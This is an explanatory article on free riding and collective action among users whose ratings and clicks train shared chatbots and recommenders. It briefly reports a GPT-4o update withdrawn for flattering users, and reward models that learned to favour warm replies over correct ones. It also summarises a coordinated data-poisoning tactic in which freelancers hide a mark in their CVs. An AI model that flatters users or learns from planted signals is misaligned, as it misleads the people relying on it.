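# Collective action and free riding among users who jointly shape a shared learning system

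## How does one user's behaviour change a system that everyone uses?

A shared learning system is a model or ranking that one company or public body runs for many people, updates from what they do, and then serves to all of them again. Examples include chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, film and product recommenders, and code-completion tools in programmers' editors. Users supply signals through ratings, clicks and replies, mostly while doing something else. The system's operator decides which signals count and how much.

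This arrangement can produce a collective-action problem, in which choices that make sense for each person add up to a result that few of them wanted. A user who spends five minutes explaining what was wrong with an answer improves, if anything, the answers that strangers will get next month, and someone who never rates anything gets the same improvement. Since the system learns from whoever gives feedback, people who coordinate their feedback may also move it in a direction the others dislike. How serious either problem is depends a good deal on how feedback is used to update the model.

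### From a thumbs-down to a new chatbot

Operators collect explicit and implicit feedback. Explicit feedback is a deliberate judgement, such as a thumbs-up, a star rating or a choice between two answers. Implicit feedback is a by-product of use, such as a click, a rephrased question or an abandoned chat. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe how Meta built fifteen versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They experimented with both kinds of feedback, recording thumbs, hearts and written comments, as well as whether the user replied within ten minutes.

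Suppose a ChatGPT user asks how long cooked rice keeps, gets a wrong answer and taps thumbs-down. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the whole conversation may then go into training, even if the user has opted out of training in general. Anthropic has a similar rule for its chatbot Claude. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company separates a rated conversation from the user's ID and then stores it for up to five years.

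Developers then filter the conversations. At Meta, Nie and colleagues first remove those that raise privacy or safety concerns, then group the remaining prompts by similarity and prune near-duplicates. Finally, they limit any single character to 3% of the sample, however popular it is, and require at least 10% of the sample to be opening exchanges. A thousand near-identical conversations therefore add far fewer than a thousand to the training data. People read some of the remaining conversations. Meta's annotators rank pairs of replies and rewrite bad ones, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Hired Contractors To Review ChatGPT Chats* (2026) describes contractors who review real ChatGPT conversations.

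Most replies never receive a rating, so the operator trains a second model, the reward model, to predict what people would have thought of them. Meta used two designs. One learns from pairs of replies. It gives each reply a score r and calculates the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B as 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a two-point lead for A raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit raters' choices. The other design is a yes-or-no classifier that estimates how likely a reply is to get, for example, a thumbs-down. One user's complaint starts to matter for others at this step, because the reward model applies what it has learned about rice to conversations whose participants never rated anything.

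The operator decides how much one user's behaviour affects the system. Nie and colleagues found that user signals were noisy even after heavy filtering, so they based the reward mainly on the judgements of trained annotators. They used only two predictors of user behaviour, one for whether the conversation would continue and one for a thumbs-up, and only to help select training examples. They left out the thumbs-down predictor.

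Then the chatbot itself changes, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process: the model writes replies to a prompt, a weighted set of reward signals rates them, and an update makes highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. An experiment at Meta shows how much the weights matter. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on the hearts that users of the Meta AI chatbot leave on replies. Only about 0.1% of replies get a heart, but the researchers raised the share to 10% of their million training examples. With this same reward model, they then trained three chatbots that differed only in the weight on hearts (0, 0.1 or 0.3); all three had weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. In a live test, the second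 chatbot drew 9.7% more hearts than the first and the third drew 28% more, while helpfulness scores fell by about 4% and 16%.

Before release, a new model goes through an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get it and others keep the old one. Meta typically gives each group 10% of traffic and compares them over a week. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use among a small number of users. Even people who ignore the rating buttons influence the decision, since their ordinary behaviour helps determine whether the model is released. A released model can reach everyone quickly. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 took two days to roll out, and OpenAI withdrew it within days because it flattered users.

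### Learning one person's taste from other people's ratings

A recommender, by contrast, must give each user a different list. Collaborative filtering does this by using the ratings of people with similar taste to predict how much a person will like an item. Suppose Ana has not seen a certain film. In the simplest version, the system weights other users by how similar their past ratings are to hers. It then calculates how far each of them rated the film above or below their own average, and adds the weighted average of those differences to Ana's average.

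Suppose Ana's ratings average 3 stars. Ben, with a weight of 0.8, gave the film 5 stars against an average of 3. Carla, with a weight of 0.2, gave it 2 against an average of 4. The system predicts that Ana would give it 3 + (0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2)/(0.8 + 0.2) = 4.2 stars, and the film goes near the top of her list. If Ben had absent-mindedly tapped 3 stars and his average had stayed the same, the prediction would have been 2.6, and Ana would probably never have come across the film. Ben's slip would have had very little effect on him and would mainly have affected people who resemble him.

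Larger systems keep a list of numbers for every user and another for every item, rather than searching for neighbours one by one. Training adjusts these numbers until combining a user's list with an item's list predicts recorded behaviour. Ben's rating therefore changes the film's numbers, which changes the prediction for everybody. Many such systems learn mainly from implicit feedback. Han and colleagues give the example of Facebook's recommendation model, which learns from clicks and other engagement.

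Users' clicks depend partly on what the system shows them. A video placed at the top gets more clicks because it is at the top. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) analyses what happens when an operator repeatedly retrains a model on the data that users produce in response to the previous one. In each round, the operator chooses the model with the smallest error on that data. If users' behaviour responds weakly enough to changes in the model, and the measure of error meets certain conditions, this process settles on a model that is the best one for the data it has itself brought about. Another model might still do better on the data that its own release would produce, but the operator could not tell this from the existing data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this situation to an echo chamber. Part of what looks like users' influence on a recommender is therefore the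 effect of the operator's earlier choice of model.

### Hours or months

OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in roughly its first year, and Meta released eight versions of its character model between August 2024 and April 2025. At that pace, a user may leave before their feedback takes effect.

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, uses programmers' reactions to train its Tab model, which suggests their next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Programmers accept a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, gives a simplified example in which the model earns a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for making none. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, which is p − 0.25. A model that maximises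 this reward therefore makes a suggestion only when it estimates the chance of acceptance to be above 25%. The training method needs reactions to the current model, so the company releases new versions frequently. Releasing one and collecting the data for the next step takes an hour and a half to two hours. The resulting model, which C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) dates to September 2025, made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

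Cursor has since extended the approach to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a new version is released as often as every five hours, after automatic tests for regressions. One user's rejection in the morning can therefore affect what another user sees that afternoon. Faster releases make it more likely that contributors will still be using the system when it improves, but they also give the operator less time to notice problems with the data.

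### What stays with one user

Some feedback affects only the user who gives it. If a user tells ChatGPT to remember that she is vegetarian, only her own answers change. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* treats this memory and the training of models as separate settings. The training setting is called "Improve the model for everyone" and is on by default for personal accounts. While it is on, OpenAI may also use remembered information for training, according to its *Memory in ChatGPT*. To tell whether feedback affects other users, one can ask whether a stranger who typed the same question tomorrow would get a different answer because of it.

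Personalisation matters here because users want different things. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to summarise 5,000 people's preferences from their ChatGPT conversations in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*. About 50% favoured expansive answers and 36% concise ones; 60% wanted expert-level knowledge and 24% something a beginner could follow. A single default will disappoint many of them, however carefully they all rate responses. Jin and colleagues therefore trained a model to adapt to a summary of the individual user's preferences. All users share the model's ability to adapt, but each gets answers adapted to their own preferences.

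### The vocabulary of the problem

Economics has terms for what can go wrong in a shared system such as a restaurant-rating site. A *public good* is something that people can't be kept from using and that one person's use does not diminish. An accurate score on an open site is a public good because any diner can use it without making it less useful to the next. *Free riding* is enjoying a shared benefit without contributing to it, as a diner does by choosing every restaurant by its score but never rating any. An *externality* is an effect on others that a person does not take into account. For example, someone angry about a parking fine might give a good restaurant one star, which leads strangers to avoid it.

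*Under-provision* means that users get less of a public good than they would choose if they could make a binding agreement to contribute. If a careful review takes £2 worth of time to write and saves each of a thousand diners a penny, nobody writes one, though all thousand would be better off if each of them did. *Capture* occurs when an organised group steers the shared system towards its own goals against the interests of other users. For example, several owners might have their friends praise one another's restaurants until diners can no longer find good food by looking at the top of the list.

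A chatbot fits the first definition a little loosely, since its operator can shut out people who do not pay. But everyone with access gets the improvement, whether or not they gave feedback.

The quality of a contribution matters as well as whether it is made. Disciplined feedback takes some effort, because the user has to judge the reply rather than react to how it felt. One user likes the confident tone of the answer about rice and taps thumbs-up; another looks up the official advice, finds the answer wrong and writes down the error. Hearts on Meta AI seem to be mostly first reactions. Han and colleagues found that users tended to give them to warm or encouraging messages, friendly goodbyes and answers they took to be correct, and that the reward model trained on these hearts was poor at telling factual replies from false ones. Even a considered thumbs-down leaves much out. Frik, Bernd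 and colleagues (2026) point out in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* that a two-way vote does not show which aspect of the output decided it. Explicit feedback is therefore not always disciplined, and implicit feedback sometimes is, as when a programmer tests a suggested edit before leaving it in place.

### Telling the outcomes apart

If users under-provide feedback to a shared learning system, disciplined feedback should be scarce, and the benefit to users of having more of it should outweigh the effort of giving it. Scarce feedback from users is weak evidence by itself, since an operator that pays annotators may already have enough. Better evidence would be a case in which an operator made feedback easier or rewarded it, more people contributed, and users who had contributed nothing got measurably better results.

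A group captures a system only if its members coordinate, they shift the system lastingly towards their goal, and other users end up worse off. A flood of ratings that the operator deletes the next day does not qualify, nor does a campaign that gets a fault fixed for everyone. The size of the group needed (its critical mass) also matters, because it indicates how easily others could do the same.

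The outcome may also reflect neither free riding nor collective action. A system can serve its users well with very little feedback, or badly with plenty of feedback and no organised effort. The sign of this would be that the result barely changes when more people contribute or when the operator removes coordinated accounts, but changes a good deal when the operator chooses other signals or weights, as it did in Meta's experiment with hearts.

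## When is it worth one user's while to give careful feedback?

Economists analyse this kind of choice with the voluntary-contribution model, in which each member of a group decides how much to contribute to something that benefits all of them. Suppose a chatbot has a million users, and checking and rating an answer takes one of them effort worth 1 cent. If the resulting improvement is worth 0.001 cents to each user, including the rater, the rater ends up 0.999 cents worse off, while the improvement is worth 1,000 cents to all users combined.

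A user is 0.999 cents better off abstaining than giving one rating, whatever the others do. If nobody else rates anything, a user who gives one rating loses 0.999 cents and a user who abstains loses nothing. If everybody else gives one rating, a user who joins in gets 1,000 − 1 = 999 cents and a user who abstains gets 999.999. A million users who care only about their own gain therefore all abstain and get nothing, although each would have got 999 cents if all had given one rating.

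More generally, let b be the benefit of one rating to each user, c its cost to the user who gives it, and n the number of users. A self-interested user gives the rating only if b > c, but the group gains from it whenever nb > c. With the numbers above, any group of more than 1,000 users would gain from a rating that no self-interested user would give.

*Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) uses a common laboratory version of the model. Four players get 20 credits each per round, and every credit a player puts into a shared project returns 0.4 credits to each of the four. The group gets back 1.6 credits, but the contributor loses 0.6. If all four contribute everything, each finishes the round with 32 credits. A player who keeps everything while the other three contribute everything finishes with 44.

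Real people are less selfish than this calculation implies. Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames ran twelve experiments on free riding and found that groups provided less of a public good than would have been best for them, but a good deal more than nothing (summarised in Bogatov 2018, *Analysis of a Dynamic Voluntary Contribution Mechanism Public Good Game*). It is unclear how far this carries over to rating buttons, because a player in the four-person game recovers 40% of what they put in, compared with 0.1% for the chatbot user.

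### How much feedback would be enough?

Paul Samuelson's *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure* (1954) gave the standard answer to how much of a public good should be produced. With an ordinary good such as bread, each loaf benefits one buyer, so bakers should keep baking until the next loaf is worth no more to its buyer than it costs to make. But everyone benefits from the same unit of a public good, so the efficient amount is the one at which all users' benefits from one more unit add up to the cost of that unit.

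In practice, the tenth report of the same wrong answer adds less than the first. If every rating were worth 0.001 cents to each of a million users, each would be worth 1,000 cents in total, and users should never stop rating. If, for illustration, the first rating is worth that much, the second half as much, the third a third as much, and so on, then the kth rating is worth 1,000/k cents to all users together. This value falls to the 1-cent cost of a rating at the thousandth rating. The efficient number is therefore 1,000 ratings, which one user in a thousand could provide with one rating each.

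These diminishing returns make the pessimistic conclusion much weaker. In this example, 99.9% of users could give nothing without causing a shortage. The 1,000 ratings would be worth about 7,485 cents, of which the first hundred account for about 5,187. If a hundred people enjoyed rating answers, users would already have more than two-thirds of that benefit. Still, diminishing returns don't give anyone a reason to contribute, because even the first rating is worth only 0.001 cents to the person who gives it.

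They also apply mainly to ratings that repeat one another. After a thousand opinions on whether answers about rice are too long, the operator learns little from one more. A pharmacist who reports a wrong dose for a rarely used drug tells it something new. Nick Vincent and David Pham (2026) write in *The Paradox of Reuse in 2026* that a few people make most of the contributions to volunteer projects such as Wikipedia, and a few make especially valuable ones, but that chance plays a large part in which contributions turn out to be valuable. A project therefore needs many participants to get the valuable contributions.

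### Olson on large groups

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people with a common interest won't necessarily act on it, even if they are all rational and agree on what they want. Many social scientists had assumed that they would. If a public good costs C and is worth V to the whole group, a member who receives a fraction F of that value gains from paying for the good alone only if F × V > C, or F > C/V. For a rating that costs 1 cent and is worth 1,000 cents, C/V is one thousandth. The average user's share is one millionth, so only someone with more than a thousand times the average stake would gain from giving the rating. A firm that sends the chatbot thousands of questions a day might have a stake that large.

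Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough from the shared good that they will probably provide some of it alone. In an "intermediate" group, nobody gains enough to do so, but the group is small enough for members to notice who is contributing, and they may come to an agreement. A "latent" group is so large that one person's contribution makes no noticeable difference to anyone. Chatbot users mostly belong to a latent group, and they can't see whether other people have rated anything.

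Olson concluded that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests". As a group grows, each member's share of the benefit shrinks, a few members are less likely to gain enough to make providing it themselves worthwhile, and organising the group becomes harder. He argued that a member of a large group need not fear that others will stop contributing if he does, because they would not notice. Even states, which can call on patriotism, rely on taxes rather than donations. In Olson's view, members of a large group contribute only under compulsion or in return for a *selective incentive*, a reward that goes only to those who contribute.

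A smaller group of users could commit to contributing. If 2,000 of the million chatbot users agree to give one rating each, each pays 1 cent and gets 2 cents' worth of improvement. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out that such a subgroup faces the same problem. Each of the 2,000 would do better by breaking the agreement. They also can't punish the 998,000 outsiders by ending the agreement without losing their own gain.

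### When does joining a group pay?

*Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) turns Olson's reasoning into a condition for joining a collective, a group of users who coordinate the data they supply. Most of the paper is about how small a collective can be and still steer a model, but the discussion at the end covers why anyone would join.

Let α be the collective's share of all users and S(α) the success that a collective of this size achieves. A member gets S(α) and pays a cost c. An outsider pays nothing and gets γS(α), where γ is the fraction of the benefit that reaches people who stay out. Joining pays if

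S(α) − c > γS(α).

Moving the terms with S to one side gives (1 − γ)S(α) > c: the part of the benefit that only members get must exceed the cost of membership. Dividing by 1 − γ gives the condition

S(α) > c/(1 − γ).

Suppose S is the probability of success, success is worth 1 to a member and c is 0.1. If outsiders get half the benefit (γ = 0.5), the threshold is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so joining is worthwhile when the collective has more than a 20% chance of success. If they get 95% of it, the threshold is 0.1/0.05 = 2. No probability is that high, so joining isn't worthwhile even if everybody else has joined and success is certain. The threshold reaches 1 at γ = 0.9, so joining is never worthwhile at or above that value. If outsiders get the full benefit (γ = 1), the divisor is zero and the original inequality becomes S(α) − c > S(α), which is false for any positive c, however large the collective.

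Below that limit, abstaining is best only while the collective is small, whereas in the voluntary-contribution model it is always best. Once the collective passes the threshold, everyone has a reason to join and it sustains itself. Hardt and colleagues therefore consider a sponsor who pays people to join until the collective reaches that threshold. Suppose, for example, that the chance of success equals the collective's share of users, with c = 0.1 and γ = 0.5 as before. The first person to join needs a payment of 0.1, someone who joins when the collective has reached 10% of users needs 0.05, and beyond 20% nobody needs a payment.

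The value of γ depends on what the collective wants. If its members make a chatbot more accurate for everyone, γ is close to 1 and nobody has a self-interested reason to join. Hardt and colleagues also describe freelancers who put an inconspicuous mark in their CVs and teach a platform's model to associate it with high qualifications. A freelancer who doesn't use the mark gains little or nothing, so γ is close to 0 and joining is worthwhile as soon as the chance of success exceeds 10%. Users thus have more reason to organise for something that only members will enjoy than for something that would help everyone. These incentives could lead users both to give too little careful feedback and to try to capture the system for their own benefit.

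Hardt and colleagues call their derivation simplistic. It assumes that all users have the same costs and the same stake, and that they know how large the collective is and how likely it is to succeed, which users of a commercial chatbot rarely know. It also assumes that the operator never reacts and that nobody cancels their subscription before the next version comes out. Careless feedback counts as much as careful feedback, because only the number of members matters. The paper leaves open how collectives form and who has most reason to join them. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025), which reviews later work on such collectives, still lists free riding among the challenges.

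### People with more at stake than others

The assumption that everyone has the same stake matters most. *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (Oliver and Marwell, 1988) drops it and reaches almost the opposite conclusion to Olson's. The paper starts with how the cost of a good depends on the number of people who share it. Suppose half the members of a department want to use a shared computer terminal at any one time. A department of 10 needs five terminals, and a department of 100 needs fifty. Someone who buys one for everybody improves their own access by a tenth in the small department and by only a hundredth in the large one. In cases like this, Olson is right that a larger group makes collective action harder.

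Other goods, such as a bridge, cost the same to provide however many people benefit, which Oliver and Marwell call jointness of supply. Feedback is similar, since reporting a wrong answer takes as long on a chatbot with a thousand users as on one with a million. In the example at the start of this section, the giver gets back 0.001 cents whether there are a million users or a billion. The rating costs more than that, so the giver loses however many users there are.

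Additional users make it more likely that someone has an unusually large stake. If a fraction p of people would do all the work themselves, the probability that a group of n contains at least one of them is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.01, this is about 10% for a group of 10, about 60% for 100, and practically certain for 1,000. Oliver and Marwell give the example of power cuts, when many people leave it to others to ring the electricity company, but someone nearly always rings. Similarly, if one chatbot user in 100,000 cared enough about a particular fault to describe it carefully, a million users would produce ten such reports on average.

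When nobody can pay the whole cost alone, a larger group may need fewer contributors. Oliver and Marwell imagine computer users who chip in for a $125 program. If everyone is willing to give exactly $5, it takes 25 people. If the average is still $5 but a few people would give much more, it takes 15 people in a group of 100, 9 in a group of 1,000 and 7 in a group of 10,000, because larger groups contain more of these large givers.

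Olson saw part of this in a footnote, where he allowed that a large group might get a little of a very cheap good if one member gained enough to pay for it alone and its cost stayed the same as millions of others joined. He thought such cases trivial in practice, and added that the amount would fall far short of what the group needed, since the person who paid would have no reason to provide more as others joined. Chatbot feedback is much closer to the case in this footnote than to the lobbies and trade unions he mainly wrote about. Oliver and Marwell give good reason to expect that someone will report a common fault, but Olson's point that too little will be provided still holds. How much the shortfall harms users depends on how quickly further reports become less useful.

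Oliver and Marwell also concede Olson's point that collective action almost never consists of small contributions from thousands or millions of isolated people, which is what an operator hopes for when it puts a thumbs-up button under every answer. They argue that a small number of highly interested people make most of the contributions, and that it helps if these people know one another. These people may not care about the same things as other users. A programmer who uses a chatbot eight hours a day has good reason to report bad code but very little reason to report bad advice about feeding a baby.

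### Giving for its own sake

A user may also care about other people. Since a rating is worth about 1,000 cents to the other 999,999 users together, someone who values a stranger's cent at a thousandth of their own comes out slightly ahead by giving it. Unlike self-interest, this motive gets stronger as the number of users grows. It depends on the user believing that the rating has some effect. It also fades once others have given enough feedback, because a person who cares only about the result has no reason to add the ten-thousandth report of the same mistake.

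The economist James Andreoni distinguished this pure altruism from warm glow, the satisfaction people get from giving itself. If the glow is worth w to a user, they give a rating when b + w > c. In the example, w must exceed 0.999 cents. Neither the size of the group nor the number of ratings already given affects this condition, so warm glow could explain why people contribute even when it makes no noticeable difference.

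*Good Question!* (2026) reports evidence on such motives from an experiment on the programming site Stack Overflow. People whose questions the researchers anonymously upvoted went on to contribute more, including by answering other users' questions. This shows that appreciation matters to people who already post in public. Chatbot users who tap a feedback button get no such response from other users, and a warm glow in Andreoni's sense would not depend on one.

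Warm glow may also increase the quantity of feedback more than its quality. Suppose a user gets half a cent's worth of satisfaction from helping. That justifies a quick tap, which costs a tenth of a cent, but not checking the answer first, which costs a whole cent. Warm glow leads people to give disciplined feedback only if they get more satisfaction from doing it properly.

### Feedback that pays for itself

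Some feedback benefits the giver immediately. A user who tells a chatbot that its answer is wrong, and why, will often get a better one in reply. If the better answer is worth 2 cents to the user and the correction takes 1 cent's worth of effort, the user will make it for their own benefit alone. The operator can use the correction as implicit feedback. Similarly, programmers accept or reject suggestions in Cursor's editor because they want working code.

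Olson explained the survival of large lobbying organisations in much the same way. Their members join for other benefits, and the lobbying is a by-product. Vincent and Pham think that AI tools have made such by-products far more common. Many visitors to Stack Overflow only read others' posts, whereas almost everyone who uses a coding agent (an AI system that carries out programming tasks) generates valuable data, unless they have opted out of training. The most pessimistic free-rider argument, that a large group gets practically nothing, is therefore wrong for systems that learn from ordinary use.

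But people correct an answer for their own benefit only while they still need a better one. Someone who gets food poisoning and discovers a week later that the chatbot's advice about rice was wrong gains almost nothing by going back to say so. A doctor who recognises an error in an answer she didn't need also gains almost nothing by correcting it. A user who never notices the error won't correct it, and may even thank the chatbot. Private benefits therefore encourage feedback on faults that users notice at once and want fixed, such as code that doesn't run, much more than feedback that requires checking or hindsight.

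### Is it a public good if a company owns it?

A commercial chatbot is only loosely a public good, since its owner can exclude people, but few things meet the strict definition. KEI's *Social Goods* reproduces a 1955 passage in which Samuelson calls his own version a "strong polar case". In *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, the economist James Buchanan describes the usual definition as highly restrictive. Economists call something a *club good* if its owner can exclude people but one member's use leaves no less for the others, as with an uncrowded swimming pool. A chatbot fits this description fairly well. Each additional user takes up computing power, but an improvement that came from someone's feedback doesn't shrink when more people benefit from it.

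Vincent and Pham describe today's AI products as subsidised club goods. People who once answered questions on Stack Overflow, where anyone could read and reuse the answers, now solve similar problems in private sessions with a chatbot or coding agent. The company gets the record of each session and may use it to train its next model, which it then offers to the public, often at a loss. Users still help one another, but through the model. Vincent and Pham accept that most people would rather have a good coding agent than a copy of Stack Overflow's data, and that more people may be getting more from this arrangement than from the old one.

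They worry that the public benefit may not last. They call the situation a quasi-enclosure, a term from Salomé Viljoen's *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*. Enclosure means turning something held in common into private property, and this is only "quasi" because the public still benefits for now. A company can raise its prices, withdraw the product or offer it to different customers, whereas anyone who has a copy of a public archive can keep using it. Two equally good models could therefore have very different long-term effects if one operator published its users' conversations and the other kept them private.

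A subscription fee doesn't remove the incentive to free ride, because it excludes only people who don't pay, and subscribers who give no feedback still get the better model. Olson defined a public good in relation to a particular group. His example was a parade, which is a public good for people whose windows overlook the route, although others have to buy a ticket for the stands. Similarly, a better model is a public good among subscribers. This would change only if the operator made access or price depend on contributions, which it can do because it can exclude people.

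Ownership changes the operator's incentives more. If a company can turn even a tenth of the 1,000 cents into revenue, a rating is worth 100 cents to it, so it would pay the 1 cent the rating costs, or hire annotators. In Olson's terms, the operator makes the group privileged. This may fix much of the under-provision, but the company will buy the feedback that raises its revenue, which can differ from the feedback users would have paid for together.

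Ownership matters to users mainly if they give feedback for the sake of others. Suppose the company raises its prices until it takes 90% of the benefit of every improvement. A purely self-interested user would lose 0.9999 cents by giving a rating, up from 0.999, and still abstains. But the other users now gain only about 100 cents from the rating, so a user who gives it for their sake would need to care roughly ten times as much about strangers to find it worthwhile. The benefit could even become negative. Vincent and Pham imagine a company that ends its $200-a-month subscriptions and sells $100,000-a-month packages to employers who want to replace their workers. A programmer who expected that would have reason to withhold feedback even if giving it took no effort.

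## How much feedback do chatbot users give, and which users give it?

If the free-rider argument is right, chatbot users should rarely use rating buttons but should often correct answers they still need. Google's records of its own programmers fit both predictions. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied a chat assistant in Google's internal code editor, which has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons for every reply. More than 10,000 people used the assistant between March and May 2025. The researchers excluded anyone who had made ten requests or fewer, roughly the less active half of users, and picked 372 of the rest at random.

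Over nine weeks, these programmers sent about 36,000 messages in about 6,300 conversations. They rated about 200 replies (0.6% of turns) in about 120 conversations (2%). Each conversation belongs to one person, so at most about 120 of the 372 programmers rated anything, and at least two-thirds of this fairly active group gave no ratings.

Users who didn't click the feedback buttons may have had nothing to report. Nam and colleagues checked this by looking for reactions in users' next messages. They had a language model grade every message that followed a reply on a five-point scale from extremely negative to extremely positive. The model misclassified pasted error messages as angry, so a second step graded only what the programmer had written in those messages. About 7% of all turns were graded negative and 1% positive, so the method found a reaction in about 8% of turns, over 13 times as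 many as the buttons did. When two of the researchers graded a sample, the model's grade matched theirs in 75% of cases (85% for negative messages and 69% for positive ones).

About 2,500 of the 36,000 turns (7 per cent) contained signs of displeasure, but the programmers gave only 200 ratings, counting both thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Even if every rating had been a thumbs-down on one of those 2,500 turns, more than nine in ten of those turns would have gone unrated. The programmers expressed their displeasure in the next message instead, where it could help them.

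### Mostly complaints or mostly praise?

Public chat logs also contain many more reactions than the rating buttons collect. WildChat contains over a million ChatGPT conversations from people who agreed to share them in return for free access. Jin and colleagues used a language model to classify its user messages. They found that 26.5% were retries of the same request with feedback or clarification, 4.8% were retries without any, and 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. The rest were first requests or new ones. After the fifth turn, retries with feedback made up 83% of messages, probably because people who had got what they wanted had already left.

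These figures depend heavily on what counts as feedback. Jin and colleagues count even a request for more details. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that WildFeedback, a dataset that also draws on about a million ChatGPT conversations, contains feedback from only 38,992 of them, or just under 4%. The choice of classifier also matters. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled 109 conversations by hand and then gave the same messages to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, which identified only 36% of the messages they had marked as feedback.

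OpenAI's own study, *How People Use ChatGPT*, used a classifier to judge satisfaction and found that by mid-2025 positive follow-ups were over four times as common as negative ones, according to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025). By contrast, negative messages outnumbered positive ones by seven to one in Google's coding chat, and WildChat had 21 retries with feedback for every message of praise. Some of the gap must come from the definitions, since a request for more details need not be a complaint, and some from the users, since programmers soon find out when code fails. Satisfaction is also hard to judge from a transcript. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT* reports that when OpenAI's researchers checked their classifiers on 149 WildChat conversations, human annotators' agreement on the quality of an interaction was only 0.13, on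 a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. Chat logs are therefore poor evidence of how satisfied users are, though they are good evidence that users react far more often than they tap a feedback button.

Figures for the rating buttons on the big public chatbots are scarcer. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, sampled over 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The sample gives a minimum for the number of ratings in that period, but doesn't show what share of conversations people rated.

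### Who taps the buttons?

*Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. Of these, 76% had rated a reply with a thumbs up or down, 63% had compared a regenerated reply with the original, and 29% had written a comment. The researchers sought people who had given feedback and recruited partly on AI forums, so these rates don't represent ChatGPT users in general. Over half of those who gave thumbs ratings said they did so at least every other time they used ChatGPT, whereas Google's programmers rated something in one conversation in fifty. Either the survey reached people who rate unusually often, or people overestimate how often they rate.

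The survey is more useful for comparing kinds of users. Daily users were more likely than others to have used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, and people who had worked with AI or data-science tools were more likely to have written a comment, though both associations were weak. Commenters' most common main reason was to contribute to AI development, which sounds more like altruism or warm glow than self-interest. Social or ethical concern about an answer was the least common of the listed reasons.

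Cooper and Zafiroglu attribute this emphasis on performance partly to the interface. A pair of buttons under each reply encourages users to judge quickly and individually how well the system worked. Users could not discuss a problem with one another there or change a rating later, even if they fell ill the day after giving a thumbs-up to the answer about cooked rice.

Tapping a button doesn't seem to be much of an obstacle, since 95% of those who had given feedback found it easy. Among the 78 respondents who had used none of the feedback features, the most common reason was not knowing about them, given by about a third. People who don't know they can contribute are not deliberately free riding, and an operator could reach them by making the buttons more noticeable.

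The mix of people who rate can also change over time. In the Claude data, conversations in which the chatbot might distort a user's beliefs or take over their personal decisions became more common during 2025. Sharma, McCain and colleagues could not tell why. One possibility they suggest is that as the model made fewer basic mistakes, fewer people rated it for them, so emotionally charged conversations made up a larger share of the ratings. If so, an operator that saw only the ratings might wrongly conclude that its users had changed.

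### What keeps a dissatisfied user quiet?

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 16 people about what they do when a chatbot gets something wrong. Eleven regularly used chatbots for complex work such as coding and research, and five mainly used them for simpler things such as factual questions and clothing recommendations. The researchers identified four barriers to useful feedback.

The first barrier is *common ground*. In a long conversation the chatbot loses track of the task, corrections fail to bring it back, and the user starts again or does the work by hand. *Verifiability* is a problem because chatbots make things up and checking takes time. One participant checked only the general structure of an answer, and another, when short of time, copied the answer without thinking about feedback. The *communication* barrier affects people who can tell that an answer is wrong but can't explain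 why, and the chatbot rarely asks a question that would help. *Informativeness* concerns how much detail users give in their feedback. Participants often repeated the same request or made vague ones, such as for better "flow", so the chatbot had to guess what they meant.

Free riding explains little of this behaviour, because the participants wanted better answers for themselves and would have received much of the benefit of a good correction. Their reasons for giving little feedback affect whether a correction is worth the effort. Suppose again that a better answer is worth 2 cents to a user and a correction takes 1 cent's worth of effort. If the chatbot acts on only half of all corrections, the expected benefit falls to 1 cent and the user has no reason to bother. A chatbot that responds badly to correction will therefore receive less of it, and its operator will have less to learn from.

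The researchers then built FeedbackGPT, a chatbot interface with six aids aimed at these barriers, and had 20 people do one task with it and another with ordinary ChatGPT. The participants gave more and better feedback with FeedbackGPT, which is good evidence that users' motives alone do not determine how much they contribute. The experiment did not test whether the extra feedback would have improved the chatbot for anyone else.

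### Does implicit feedback solve the problem?

On an optimistic view, feedback buttons hardly matter, because users also react to answers in the conversation itself. The operator already has the transcripts, and collecting reactions from them takes no extra effort from users. Jin and colleagues note that even a small percentage of today's chatbot traffic is a very large amount of data.

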